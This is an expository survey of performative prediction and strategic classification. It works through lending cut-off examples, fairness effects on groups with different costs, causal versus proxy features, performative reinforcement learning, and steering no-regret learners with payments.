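| Method | Deployments while learning | What the operator must know | Harm while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Repeated until the policy settles | Nothing about the reaction | Everyone lives under each intermediate policy |
| Training through a response model | None, once the operator has measured costs | What agents want, know and can change | Little at first, but a wrong model affects everyone at launch |
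| Plug-in method | One planned set of varied policies | A suitable family of models for D(θ) | Some people get policies chosen for information |
| Trying nearby policies | Several for each step | Nothing about the reaction, but the risk must be convex to guarantee the optimum | Usually small changes, over a long period |
| Bandit method | Potentially thousands | Upper limits on ε and K | People may live under very bad policies before the operator rules them out |
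| Robust method | None, once the operator has set a range | A range that includes the real reaction | Less risk of disaster, but possibly a needlessly cautious policy |

For a lender that waits a year to see who defaults, a plug-in method is usually the most practical. The lender can test several policies at once on small, randomly chosen groups. With most of the other methods that learn from deployments, it has to wait for one result before choosing the next policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also conclude that a somewhat wrong model can beat a model-free method when data are scarce.

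The lender should be suspicious if the fitted model recommends a policy far from any the lender has tried. Optimisation favours policies whose risk the model underestimates, and the model's errors are likely to be largest where it has no data. The lender can first deploy the policy to a small random group and compare the observed loss with the prediction, which would reveal a large error before it affected everyone. A traffic app can run many more trials than a lender because drivers react within hours, but if it shows different forecasts to small groups, it may miss the congestion that appears when everyone sees the same forecast.

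## Which reactions should a policy discourage, and which should it encourage?

Every method for choosing a policy needs a loss function, which depends on what the operator wants. A bank may want accurate decisions after applicants have reacted, a small burden on those applicants, or applicants who become better borrowers. These aims can require different policies.

The earlier bank with a cut-off of 600 is an example. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, each extra point costs an applicant 0.02, and ten applicants start at each score. Suppose that everyone who starts at 600 or above is qualified, meaning that they will repay, and that applicants raise their scores only by gaming. This table gives total costs, in units of the value of one approval.

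| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants accepted | Cost to qualified applicants | Cost to unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 0 | 255 |
| 625 | 250 | 65 | 190 |
| 650 | 0 | 255 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off to 650 screens out everyone who only climbed, because nobody who starts below 600 will climb that far. But a qualified applicant at 630, who used to pass without any effort, now needs 0.4 units of effort. Total effort is 255 units under all three cut-offs, so a higher cut-off only shifts effort from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

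A bank would choose a cut-off of 650 if it cared only about accuracy, and 600 if it cared only about the burden on its qualified applicants. If applicants gain points by closing unused credit cards, neither cut-off makes anyone a better borrower. To do that, the bank would have to award points for something else, such as paying off debts. If every way of reaching 600 made an applicant reliable, a cut-off of 600 would cause no mistakes and create 500 reliable borrowers. A cut-off of 650 would create none, because only applicants who were already reliable would raise their scores.

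### The price of accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that the conflict between accuracy and the social burden on qualified people is general under certain assumptions. Their measure of this burden includes qualified people who would find it too great and give up.

Their main assumption is that looking more likely to repay takes more effort the bigger the increase, looking less likely takes none, and all profiles with the same likelihood of repayment take equal effort to reach. Applicants then aim for the lowest likelihood that the bank accepts, so every policy, however complicated, works like a cut-off on likelihood. Without gaming, the best cut-off is one half. If applicants game the policy, accuracy rises as the bank moves the cut-off above one half, until reaching it is only just worth the effort for an applicant with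 even odds of repaying. Each gain in accuracy also raises the social burden.

The result wouldn't hold if the bank could find evidence that honest applicants can easily supply but others would struggle to fake, perhaps a payslip that it checks with the employer. The assumption that reacting is equally hard for all applicants rules this out. Milli and colleagues also assume that all reactions are gaming, and say that a higher burden may be acceptable if the policy leads people to improve.

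They recommend choosing a cut-off between the two extremes. An aid organisation deciding who needs help after a disaster, for example, loses resources to people who game its rule, but a strict rule heavily burdens people in desperate need. Stable policies can provide such a compromise. Milli and colleagues showed that, under some further conditions, the stable cut-offs form an unbroken range that ends at the most accurate one. In the lending example, this range runs from 625 to 650. Retraining upwards from 600 would stop at 625, where the burden on qualified applicants is about a quarter of what it would be at 650.

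### When reacting is harder for some people

Now suppose half of the applicants, group B, pay 0.04 per point, while group A still pays 0.02. A qualified member of group B who starts at 610 would have to spend 1.6 to reach 650. Approval is worth only 1, so she stays at 610 and the bank refuses her.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied an operator that knows both groups' costs but must apply the same rule to everyone. This is the usual legal position when the groups differ by race or sex. In the example, a cut-off of 650 would be perfect for group A and one of 625 would be perfect for group B. With ten applicants from each group at every score, the choices between them look like this:

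| Cut-off | Unqualified members of A accepted | Qualified members of B refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 640 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 650 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Every mistake favours group A or harms group B. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for any cut-off worth considering and, when costs are linear, for rules that use several characteristics. The total in the last column stays the same because the groups are equally large, applicants are spread evenly and each point costs the same as the last. Under these conditions the cut-offs are equally accurate, so the bank could avoid harming group B without making more mistakes. But if points become more expensive at higher scores and the groups' costs are proportional, the most accurate cut-off is the strictest one, which refuses qualified members of group B.

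Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in the social burden. If one group's costs are κ times the other's and the qualified members of both groups have the same characteristics, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden of the group with lower costs. In this example, κ is 2 and qualified applicants start between 600 and 649. Raising the cut-off from 625 to 650 increases the average burden from 0.13 to 0.51 in group A and from 0.26 to 1.02 in group B. The gap therefore also grows from 0.13 to 0.51.

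A gap can also arise when costs are equal. Grammatical mistakes in a job application may signal carelessness, but careful people writing in a second language make them too. Qualified applicants in this group look less qualified than others and must improve their applications more to reach the cut-off. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When they assumed a fixed cost per point, every increase in the cut-off widened the gap in burden between the groups. The scores are real data, but the size of the gap depends on the assumed cost.

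Helping group B with its costs can make everyone except the bank worse off. Suppose the bank starts with a cut-off of 625 and then pays half of group B's costs. Both groups now pay 0.02 per point, so the bank can eliminate its mistakes by raising the cut-off to 650. A member of group B at 610 used to pay 0.6 to reach 625 and now pays 0.8 to reach 650, even with the subsidy. Members of group A also pay more or lose their loans, and no applicant gains.

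Hu and colleagues proved that a subsidy the operator chooses in its own interest can have this effect. They also found cases where both the applicants and the operator would prefer that nobody could change their characteristics. They don't claim that subsidies usually do harm. The harm comes from the stricter rule, so an operator can avoid causing it by promising to keep its standard unchanged.

Another approach is to change the operator's objective. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives an example in which reweighting the objective discourages manipulation and makes decisions much fairer, with only a small loss to the operator. The researchers chose the numbers in the example, so it shows that such a compromise is possible but not that it is common.

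### Causal and proxy features

To encourage improvement, the operator needs to know which changes affect the outcome. A *causal feature* is one that changes the outcome when a person changes it. For example, a borrower who pays off debts changes their ability to repay. A *proxy feature*, such as the number of books in an attic, predicts an outcome without affecting it.

It is often hard to tell from records which reactions to encourage and which to discourage. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that finds that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may teach people to program well, or people who already program well may contribute more. The company would see the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions will directly raise skill only if contributing makes people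 better programmers.

They define the improvement that a policy brings about as

(average outcome after people react to the policy) − (average outcome without the policy).

If this is positive, the policy encourages improvement. The definition concerns the average, so a policy can qualify even if some people only game it.

When choosing which features to reward, an operator should consider how much effort each change takes people, as well as which features are causal and which are proxies. Suppose that practice raises skill and that contributions only reflect it. In the earlier formula, d = C⁻¹w, let the diagonal entries of C be 1 for practice and 2 for contributions, and let the company put a weight of 1 on contributions alone. If practising makes contributing easier, with an off-diagonal entry of −1, people increase both by one unit. Their skill rises even though the company gives no weight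 to practice. If the two activities don't interact, people add half a unit of contributions and their skill stays the same.

Well-intended incentives can also fail. Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gubler, Larkin and Pierce that suggests rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive.

### Why incentives for improvement require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues proved that designing such incentives is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. They imagine a tool that can solve any incentive problem. Given records and people's costs, it either returns a policy that improves the chosen outcome or reports that no such policy exists. Suppose the records show that practice and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. A researcher could use the tool to find out:

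1. Choose skill as the outcome to improve.
2. Specify costs that make practice free to change and everything else too expensive.
3. Ask for a policy that raises average skill.

If practice causes skill, some change in practice raises skill, and a policy can reward that change, so the tool must return a policy. If skill causes practice, changing how much people practise doesn't affect their skill, so the tool must report failure. Running the tool on every linked pair of characteristics therefore reveals which one causes the other. Ordinary records generally don't contain this information, so the tool must have obtained it another way, such as from an experiment.

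The proof assumes that the researcher knows which characteristics are directly linked, that causes never run in a circle, and that no hidden factor affects two characteristics at once. It also assumes that for every cause, some change in it raises its effect on average. This last assumption would fail if, for example, practice helped some people and harmed others equally, and nothing in the records distinguished them. Practice would then affect skill, but no policy could use it to raise average skill.

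The result applies to a tool that works on every problem, so a bank that already knows that paying off debts makes people more reliable doesn't have to discover how all their other characteristics are related. Miller and colleagues conclude that attempts to encourage improvement without any causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, but they say they haven't shown causal inference to be impossible.

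### Which kinds of effort can a rule bring about?

Even an operator that knows the causes may see only the results of people's effort, not the effort itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse a teacher who sees only a student's test and homework marks. The student has limited time and can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test or copy her homework.

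Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and her homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more than studying does. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best use of her time when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either mark.

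In general, some choice of weights can make the student study unless she could get the same marks in less time without studying. To replace one hour of study, she would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so studying is quicker. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, she would need only 48 minutes in total, and no choice of weights could make her study.

A more complicated rule wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if some rule that rewards better marks can bring about a given use of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too. They also gave an efficient way to find the weights. But the weights that encourage studying may differ from those that predict best. A regression on data from students who didn't know the rule might put 90% of the weight on the test because it measured their knowledge well. Once the teacher announced this rule, the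 student would cheat. Finding the most accurate rule among those that encourage the right effort can be computationally hard.

The teacher also has to know how much each activity raises each mark, and the student has to know that studying will help with both. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to characteristics that affect one another and to agents who know only part of the policy or of the causal relations. The paper describes which linear policies lead to the desired effort when agents know everything, and shows that finding one can still be computationally difficult. For agents with incomplete knowledge, its design guidance comes from numerical experiments.

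### Learning causes from the reactions

An operator that doesn't know what causes the outcome can use people's reactions to find out. Suppose the teacher counts online quizzes towards the grade in a randomly chosen half of her classes, and forum posts in the other half. All the students later take the same exam, which doesn't depend on her grades. Compared with earlier classes, students in the first group take ten more quizzes each and score 2 marks higher. Those in the second group write many more posts but score no higher. This suggests that the quizzes help and that forum posts are only a proxy.

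Podimata describes a 2020 study in which Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod developed efficient methods of this kind for linear problems. They separate three goals: improving people's outcomes, predicting outcomes accurately after people react, and estimating the causal effect of each characteristic. The problem is easier than the one Miller and colleagues posed because the operator can try out rules and observe how people react. Bechavod and colleagues also studied linear regression in 2021, and showed that strategic behaviour can help the operator as well as hinder them.

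The distinction between the goals matters when people also change something the operator doesn't record. If counting forum posts led students to reread their textbooks, exam marks might rise even though writing posts taught them nothing. A teacher could keep the rule to improve marks, but would draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of writing posts.

These methods require that the operator can test several rules, that people react enough for the effect to show, and that the relation between characteristics and outcomes is linear. The operator must also see the outcomes. This is a serious obstacle for a bank, because it sees repayment only from people it lends to, and a loan's terms can affect whether a borrower repays.

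### Objections to rewarding only improvement

Causal features may predict poorly. The number of books in a home could predict a child's prospects better than any habit her parents can change, so a school that ignored it might make worse choices. The theory gives no general figure for how much accuracy an operator would lose by excluding proxies. But a policy doesn't have to exclude all of them. In Kenya, incoming calls cost about 30 times as much to manipulate as texts sent, so a lender could use incoming calls with little risk of gaming, although this would bring about little improvement. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) aims for accuracy and lets the policy use both causal features and proxies. This requires predicting how people will change their characteristics and how those changes will affect the outcome.

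It may also be unfair to demand improvement from people who have fewer means to achieve it. Paying off debts, for example, is easier for someone with a high wage. Hu and colleagues warn that unequal access to the means of improvement could be an even greater problem when the improvement is real, because the resulting inequality looks deserved. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that gave all new parents an extra year before their tenure decision. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, possibly because men had more time for research. An operator can directly support people with fewer means or lower the standard for them, but the lending example showed that support fails if the operator then raises the standard.

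A different objection is that gaming can be informative. The economist Michael Spence analysed how job applicants use signals that take effort or money to show employers their quality. If good applicants find a signal easier to send than bad ones do, sending it reveals something about them even if it teaches them nothing. The cut-off of 650 is similar, because only qualified applicants find the climb worthwhile. However, they bear the burden of informing the bank. If the difficulty of climbing depends on wealth and not on reliability, the signal mainly shows who is rich.

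This all assumes that someone has decided what counts as improvement. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the label usually reflects the operator's point of view. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, even by gaming it. Reactions can also be good or bad by degrees. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want teachers to work harder, work more effectively and teach more. Nobody defends cheating, but coaching and shifting time towards tested material are harder to classify.

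Some reactions are harmful even when no one is trying to deceive. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe Virginia Eubanks's argument about a tool that predicts risks to children partly from a family's use of public services. Parents might give up food stamps or public housing for fear that the tool will label them high risk. The family would be worse off, and an operator that checks only for false information would miss it.

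The philosopher Donal Khosrowi doubts that either welcoming or suppressing such influence works as a general approach. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, he thinks that choosing a model for its effects can let values undermine the model's credibility, while trying to cancel the effects may give up real benefits. A bank could avoid part of this dilemma by separating its forecast from its decision. It would estimate each applicant's chance of repayment as accurately as possible, then disclose which points it awards to encourage a change in behaviour. Applicants could then dispute the bank's aims without disputing its estimates.

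## How does the best policy change when its effects build up over time?

A bank that has decided what it wants from its applicants must also decide how soon it wants to achieve it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic theory of performative prediction, the environment reacts to every policy as if it were the first one deployed. The theory therefore leaves out slow reactions and the lasting effects of decisions. For example, a borrower who defaults this year will find it harder to get a loan next year.

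### When people react a few at a time

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next data depend on the present data as well as on the policy. If d is the present distribution of records, deploying θ turns it into

d′ = Tr(d; θ),

where Tr is the *transition map*. The distribution map D(θ) is the special case in which d makes no difference. In one of their examples, a share δ of the population reacts to the current policy each round and everyone else stays the same:

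Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

The earlier bank example shows how this affects the choice of cut-off. Ten applicants start at each score, those who start at 600 or above are qualified, and approval is worth 50 points of effort. Suppose the same people apply every month, and each month a random fifth of them learn the current cut-off and react to it.

| Month | Share that has reacted | Mistakes with a cut-off of 600 | Mistakes with a cut-off of 650 |
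|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 49% | 244 | 256 |
| 4 | 59% | 295 | 205 |
| 6 | 74% | 369 | 131 |
| Once settled | 100% | 500 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 600, the bank mistakenly lends to unqualified applicants who raise their scores. With a cut-off of 650, it mistakenly rejects qualified applicants who don't yet know that they need a higher score. A bank that looked only at the first month would choose 600. But from the fourth month on, the 650 cut-off leads to fewer mistakes each month, and after six months it has led to fewer in total, 1,476 compared with 1,524.

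The bank can't avoid the bad start by keeping the cut-off at 600 for three months and then switching to 650. Nobody has reacted to 650 when it switches, so it still refuses 400 qualified applicants in the first month after the change.

Brown and colleagues judge a policy by its *long-run loss*. Suppose that the operator deploys θ forever and the data settle into a distribution d_θ that no longer changes, so that Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ. The long-run loss is then

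E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from d_θ.

The optimal policy is the one with the lowest long-run loss. In the bank example, the data settle at D(θ), so slow reactions delay the benefit of the 650 cut-off without changing which cut-off is optimal. This definition ignores losses incurred before the data settle, so a bank that might not survive six months of refusing good customers needs a different measure, such as total losses over a fixed period.

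### Retraining when the past leaves traces

The long-run loss only makes sense if the data settle. Brown and colleagues guarantee this by assuming a limit on how strongly the population reacts to its own past and to the policy. If the present data change by a distance a and the policy changes by a distance b, the next data change by at most ε(a + b). When ε is below 1 and the operator keeps a policy in place, the data settle to a single distribution for that policy, whatever the starting point.

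Memory makes retraining less reliable, because the effects of a change in policy accumulate. A change of one unit can move the data by ε in the first round, by a further ε² in the second, and so on, for a total of ε/(1 − ε). Brown and colleagues proved that retraining every round converges if

ε(1 + s/m) < 1,

where m and s are again the strong convexity and smoothness of the loss. This is the same as requiring the total effect, ε/(1 − ε), to be below m/s, which was the limit on ε in the theory without memory. For the squared error, m/s is 1, so the limit on ε falls from 1 to one half.

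They also showed that the limit can't be loosened in general. Their counterexample can be framed as a price forecast. Suppose next month's price is 1 + 0.6 × (this month's price) + 0.6 × (the published forecast). Retraining sets the forecast equal to the latest price, so each price is 1 plus 1.2 times the last one, and prices rise forever. If the price were just 1 + 0.6 × (the published forecast), it would settle at 2.5.

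An operator could instead wait for the data to nearly settle under each policy before refitting. This also converges under similar conditions, but the proven bound on the number of rounds is larger. Brown and colleagues compared the two schedules in a simulation of a lender with three groups of applicants, who started with identical credit records and differed only in how quickly they learned of each new policy. Waiting needed fewer refits when reactions were weak or moderate, but more time. At the moderate strength, the group quickest to learn received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under either schedule.

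Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an operator has no clear way to check that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure ε. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* drops both assumptions and lets the data depend on the whole history of policies. It extends its result on mixtures to *stable sequences* of policies. A sequence is stable if no single policy would have had a lower average loss on the same data. A stable sequence can still perform poorly, as a stable policy can.

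### What a loan does to the borrower's prospects

A decision can change people's prospects even if they never react to the rule behind it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a bank whose borrowers gain credit score when they repay and lose it when they default. As an illustration, suppose that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, a loan changes her score on average by

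75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. Suppose also that the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. Its average profit is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8, although a loan would help them on average. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average, but the bank would lose 0.25. A more generous bank that lent to people below 2/3 would harm them on average. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying would lose an average of 37.5 points.

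The next table applies these figures to a group of 600 people whose chances of repayment are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9.

| Lowest chance accepted | Number of loans | Average score change in the group | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | +6.9 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 200 | +10.0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 233 | +10.2 | −19 |
| 0.50 | 400 | +5.0 | −200 |
| 0.40 | 500 | −3.1 | −375 |

Liu and colleagues proved that profit-maximising lending never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs for their expected score to rise. Some well-known fairness rules can lower it even then. One requires the bank to lend to an equal share of two groups. If the bank lends to 83% of a much larger and richer group, the rule pushes it towards lending to 500 of the 600 people in the smaller group, and that group's average score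 falls.

Another rule requires equal lending rates among the people in each group who would repay. Liu and colleagues showed that either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups. The second rule can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. Both rules are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the group's chances of repayment, because they then correct some of its excessive caution.

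Liu and colleagues propose a more direct approach, in which the bank maximises the group's average score gain while limiting how much profit it gives up. In the table, a bank willing to give up its whole profit of 25 would lend down to 0.70 and achieve nearly all of the possible gain. This approach requires the bank to know how loans affect scores, which is harder to learn than who repays. The model also assumes that a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score, and a score is an imperfect measure of how well someone is doing. The model covers only one round of lending, partly because Liu and colleagues think changes in the wider economy could outweigh the effect of the bank's decisions over longer periods.

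### When the policy changes the environment itself

Over several rounds, each loan affects the score used for the next decision. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with such chains of decisions. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. For the bank, the state could be a borrower's score, the actions are to lend or refuse, the reward is profit, and the transition probabilities describe how the score changes after each action. The goal is a policy that earns the highest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by some γ below 1.

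Ordinary reinforcement learning can account for the effect of a loan on a borrower's next score. But it assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are the same under every policy. If borrowers learn that the bank always forgives a first default, fewer may repay, and the old probabilities would then be wrong. *Performative reinforcement learning* lets both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the policy.

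Write V(θ; φ) for the total reward from following policy θ in the environment that policy φ brings about. The two familiar goals then become:

- θ_S is stable if no θ gives a higher V(θ; θ_S);
- θ_O is optimal if no θ gives a higher V(θ; θ).

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced this framework in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that a modified form of retraining converges to a stable policy if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment. The modification adds a *regulariser* to the reward, a term that discourages extreme policies and so limits how much the policy changes in each round. They also showed that a stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one, so more rounds of retraining won't necessarily close the gap.

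*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method proven to reach the optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the precision required. Like the earlier method of trying nearby policies, it compares the results of slightly different policies. In general, such a method could stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Chen and Huang showed that this can't happen if their regulariser, a bonus for choosing actions at random, is strong enough relative to the environment's reaction.

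When agents react more strongly, the method needs a larger bonus. The resulting policy is the best one for the reward plus the bonus, which may differ from the policy that earns the most reward. The proof assumes that every policy reaches every state often enough. Halving the error can take about 16 times as many trial policies. Chen and Huang tested the method only in a simulation, where it did better than retraining.

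### Small improvements and large ones

If the environment can change abruptly, a single stable policy may not exist. In supervised learning, such as credit scoring, an operator can solve this problem by choosing at random among several policies. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the same solution works for chains of decisions. The answer depends on whether the mixture of policies has to be locally or globally stable. A mixture is *locally stable* if no small change to it would increase the reward in the environments the mixture produces. It is *globally stable* if no other policy, however different, would earn more reward in those environments.

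Mandal proved that a simple learning method always approaches local stability, with no assumption about how the environment reacts. But global stability can be impossible even for a mixture, as a simplified version of Mandal's example shows. An operator has to get through two gates in a row and chooses left or right at each. The environment responds to the policy by making the less-used side safe at both gates, while the other side always fails.

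Suppose the operator switches at random between two policies that are almost coin flips, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. Each side is then safe half the time, and the operator gets through both gates about 25% of the time. Changing the choice at only one gate doesn't help, because always going left there and flipping a coin at the other would also succeed 25% of the time. Going left at both gates would succeed whenever left was safe, or 50% of the time. But if the operator adopted that policy, the environment would make the right side safe, and the operator would never get through.

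With only one gate, the two kinds of stability are the same, which helps explain why the problem doesn't arise in one-shot prediction. With two gates, the operator can gain from a coordinated change even when each step looks worthless on its own.

A mixture can approach global stability if policies have little influence on the transitions, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. If a policy can shift the probability of any event at the next step by at most half a percentage point from a common baseline, the guarantee still allows a gap of 9. Mandal also proved that an operator with limited observations can't always avoid a gap, but this lower limit is only about 0.01 here, which leaves almost the whole range between 0.01 and 9 open.

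### Who adapts faster

The bank that chose a cut-off of 650 relied on being the leader in a Stackelberg game. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, argues that the relative speed at which the two sides adapt determines who leads. If the bank rarely changes its policy, applicants have time to find their best reply, and the bank learns how each policy performs after that reply.

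If the bank refits many times before applicants change their behaviour, the order is reversed, so applicants lead and the bank follows. Applicants see whether a change was worthwhile only after the bank has responded to it. They therefore learn which changes help them once the bank's response is taken into account, which is what a leader needs to know.

In the bank example, each side would do better by leading. Suppose applicants could act together and knew that the bank would refit immediately. The 250 unqualified applicants between 575 and 599 could each climb 25 points, which would spread them evenly between 600 and 624. The bank would then find ten qualified and ten unqualified applicants at each of those scores. If a few of the unqualified applicants held back, the bank's best reply would be to accept everyone from 600. The unqualified applicants who climbed would each spend 0.5 to get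 a loan worth 1, and qualified applicants would spend nothing. If the bank led with a cut-off of 650, it would avoid those roughly 250 mistaken loans, but qualified applicants would spend 255 in total.

The operator and the agents sometimes agree on who should move first. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a form of *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in which only unqualified agents change their characteristics. They prove that the agents are never worse off leading than following, because if the agents commit to the change they would have made as followers, the operator's best reply is the policy it would have chosen as leader. They also find standard learning problems in which the operator prefers to follow.

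This analysis treats the agents as a single player, but thousands of separate applicants can't normally agree to hold back, and each would be tempted to raise her score as far as suited her. An operator that retrains very often should still expect to lose the benefits of commitment, since applicants have little reason to believe that next week's cut-off will match today's.

### When there are only a few lenders

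Applicants usually face several lenders, who also learn from one another. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, model a population in which lenders set either a medium or a high cut-off. Good applicants, who would repay anyway, can leave their profiles alone or pay to improve them. Bad applicants can fake a better profile at a low cost or become reliable at a higher one. Lenders with a high cut-off accept only good applicants who have paid to improve their profiles, and reject everyone else, including bad applicants who have become reliable.

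From time to time, a lender or applicant compares itself with another of the same kind and may copy it, with a higher chance if the other is doing better. Occasionally one tries a strategy at random. Couto and colleagues calculated how often the population would be in each state in the long run.

If medium cut-offs can't detect faking, the population often ends up in a state where lenders are strict, good applicants pay for improvements they shouldn't need, and bad applicants fake and get refused. To see how much of this harm comes from faking, Couto and colleagues considered an ideal classifier that detects all faking without a high cut-off. They used a population of 100 lenders, 100 good applicants and 100 bad ones. Nearly all the time, lenders used the medium cut-off, good applicants paid nothing and bad applicants became reliable.

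With 10 lenders and 290 applicants, evenly divided between good and bad, the harmful state returned about 14% of the time even with the ideal classifier, probably by chance. In the good state, a strict lender earns 15 less per applicant than the others, but copying in this model is so noisy that a lender comparing itself with the strict one still copies it 43% of the time. One strict lender among 10 has a 1% or 2% chance of eventually converting all the rest, but the chance is practically zero among 100.

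Once all the lenders are strict, good applicants have to pay to be accepted, and bad applicants gain nothing by becoming reliable, so they fake because it is cheaper. A lender that returned to the medium cut-off would accept the same good applicants and detect the same fakers. It would earn no more than its strict competitors, so the lenders have no profit motive to change back.

The figure of 14% depends on how noisy the copying is, and real banks probably compare profits more carefully than these lenders do. Having fewer lenders doesn't always make the harmful state more common, because a small group is easier for one strategy to take over but also tries new strategies less often. When 80% of applicants were good and the classifier could be fooled, the harmful state was most common with about 30 lenders. Under the ideal classifier, the lenders' accuracy hardly changed when the harmful state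 appeared, so to detect it a regulator would have to track how much good applicants spend to get accepted as well as accuracy.

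## How can agents that are still learning be steered to a chosen outcome?

A regulator might want to move a market from one lasting outcome to a better one, for example when all lenders have become strict, as in the model by Couto and colleagues. This is the *steering problem*, in which several agents learn from experience which actions benefit them, and an operator that can't command them uses payments or advice to get them to settle on its chosen outcome.

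Suppose that two firms decide every month whether to cooperate on a joint project or play safe. Each firm's payoff depends on what the other does:

| | Other firm cooperates | Other firm plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Play safe | 3 | 3 |

If both firms cooperate, neither gains by changing its action alone, and the same is true if both play safe, so both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the other firm cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average, which is more than the 3 from playing safe only when p is above 75%. Firms that start out cooperating with a lower probability than 75% learn to play safe, and each earns 3 instead of 4.

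Now suppose the operator promises 3.1 to any firm that cooperates alone. Cooperating then earns 4 instead of 3 if the other firm cooperates, and 3.1 instead of 3 if it doesn't. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other firm does, so both firms learn to cooperate. From then on the operator owes nothing, because neither firm is cooperating alone.

### Why experiments keep costing money

Learners keep trying the other action even after finding the better one. Suppose each firm picks at random in 10% of months, and so plays safe in 5% of months. Exactly one firm then cooperates in 9.5% of months, and the operator pays an average of 0.29 a month for as long as the firms keep experimenting.

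A firm that experiments this much forever is not a no-regret learner, because it always earns about 0.05 a month less than it would by cooperating every time. A no-regret learner has to make such mistakes less and less often. If each firm has played safe 100 times after 10,000 months and 1,000 times after a million, the operator has paid at most 620 after 10,000 months and at most 6,200 after a million. The total keeps growing, but the average falls from at most 0.062 a month to at most 0.0062.

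### Payments that vanish on average

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, a revised version of work they first circulated in 2023, turned this idea into a general theory. They assume only that each agent's average regret goes to zero at a rate the operator can bound. Steering succeeds if it meets two requirements as the number of rounds grows:

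- the average payment the operator actually makes goes to zero;
- the outcomes become indistinguishable from those of the target equilibrium.

The first requirement ignores promises that the operator never has to keep, like the 3.1 once both firms cooperate.

A fixed total budget can't meet these requirements for all no-regret learners. Zhang and colleagues proved this with a different coordination game, but their argument also applies to the two firms. Suppose the operator can spend 1,000 in total. As long as it offers 3 or less for cooperating alone, both firms can keep playing safe without regret. If it offers 3.1, one firm can cooperate alone and collect the money while the other plays safe. After 322 such months, the operator can no longer afford the promised payment, and both firms go back to playing safe. The second firm missed a payoff of 4 in those months, but a fixed number of missed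 chances doesn't affect its long-run average. Most learning algorithms would settle on cooperation long before the money ran out, so the result affects what an operator can guarantee more than what it should expect.

For games in which the agents choose once per round and at the same time, a simple payment rule is enough. Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The operator pays each agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium

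- a small bonus α, whatever the others do;
- a further 1 if any other agent fails to play its part.

The second payment covers the most an agent could lose by playing its part when others don't. The bonus breaks ties, since at some equilibria an agent could switch to another action at no cost. Together they make playing one's part better by at least α in every case. If r is the agents' combined average regret, then

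- someone departs from the target in at most r/α of the rounds;
- the average payment to each agent is at most α + r/α.

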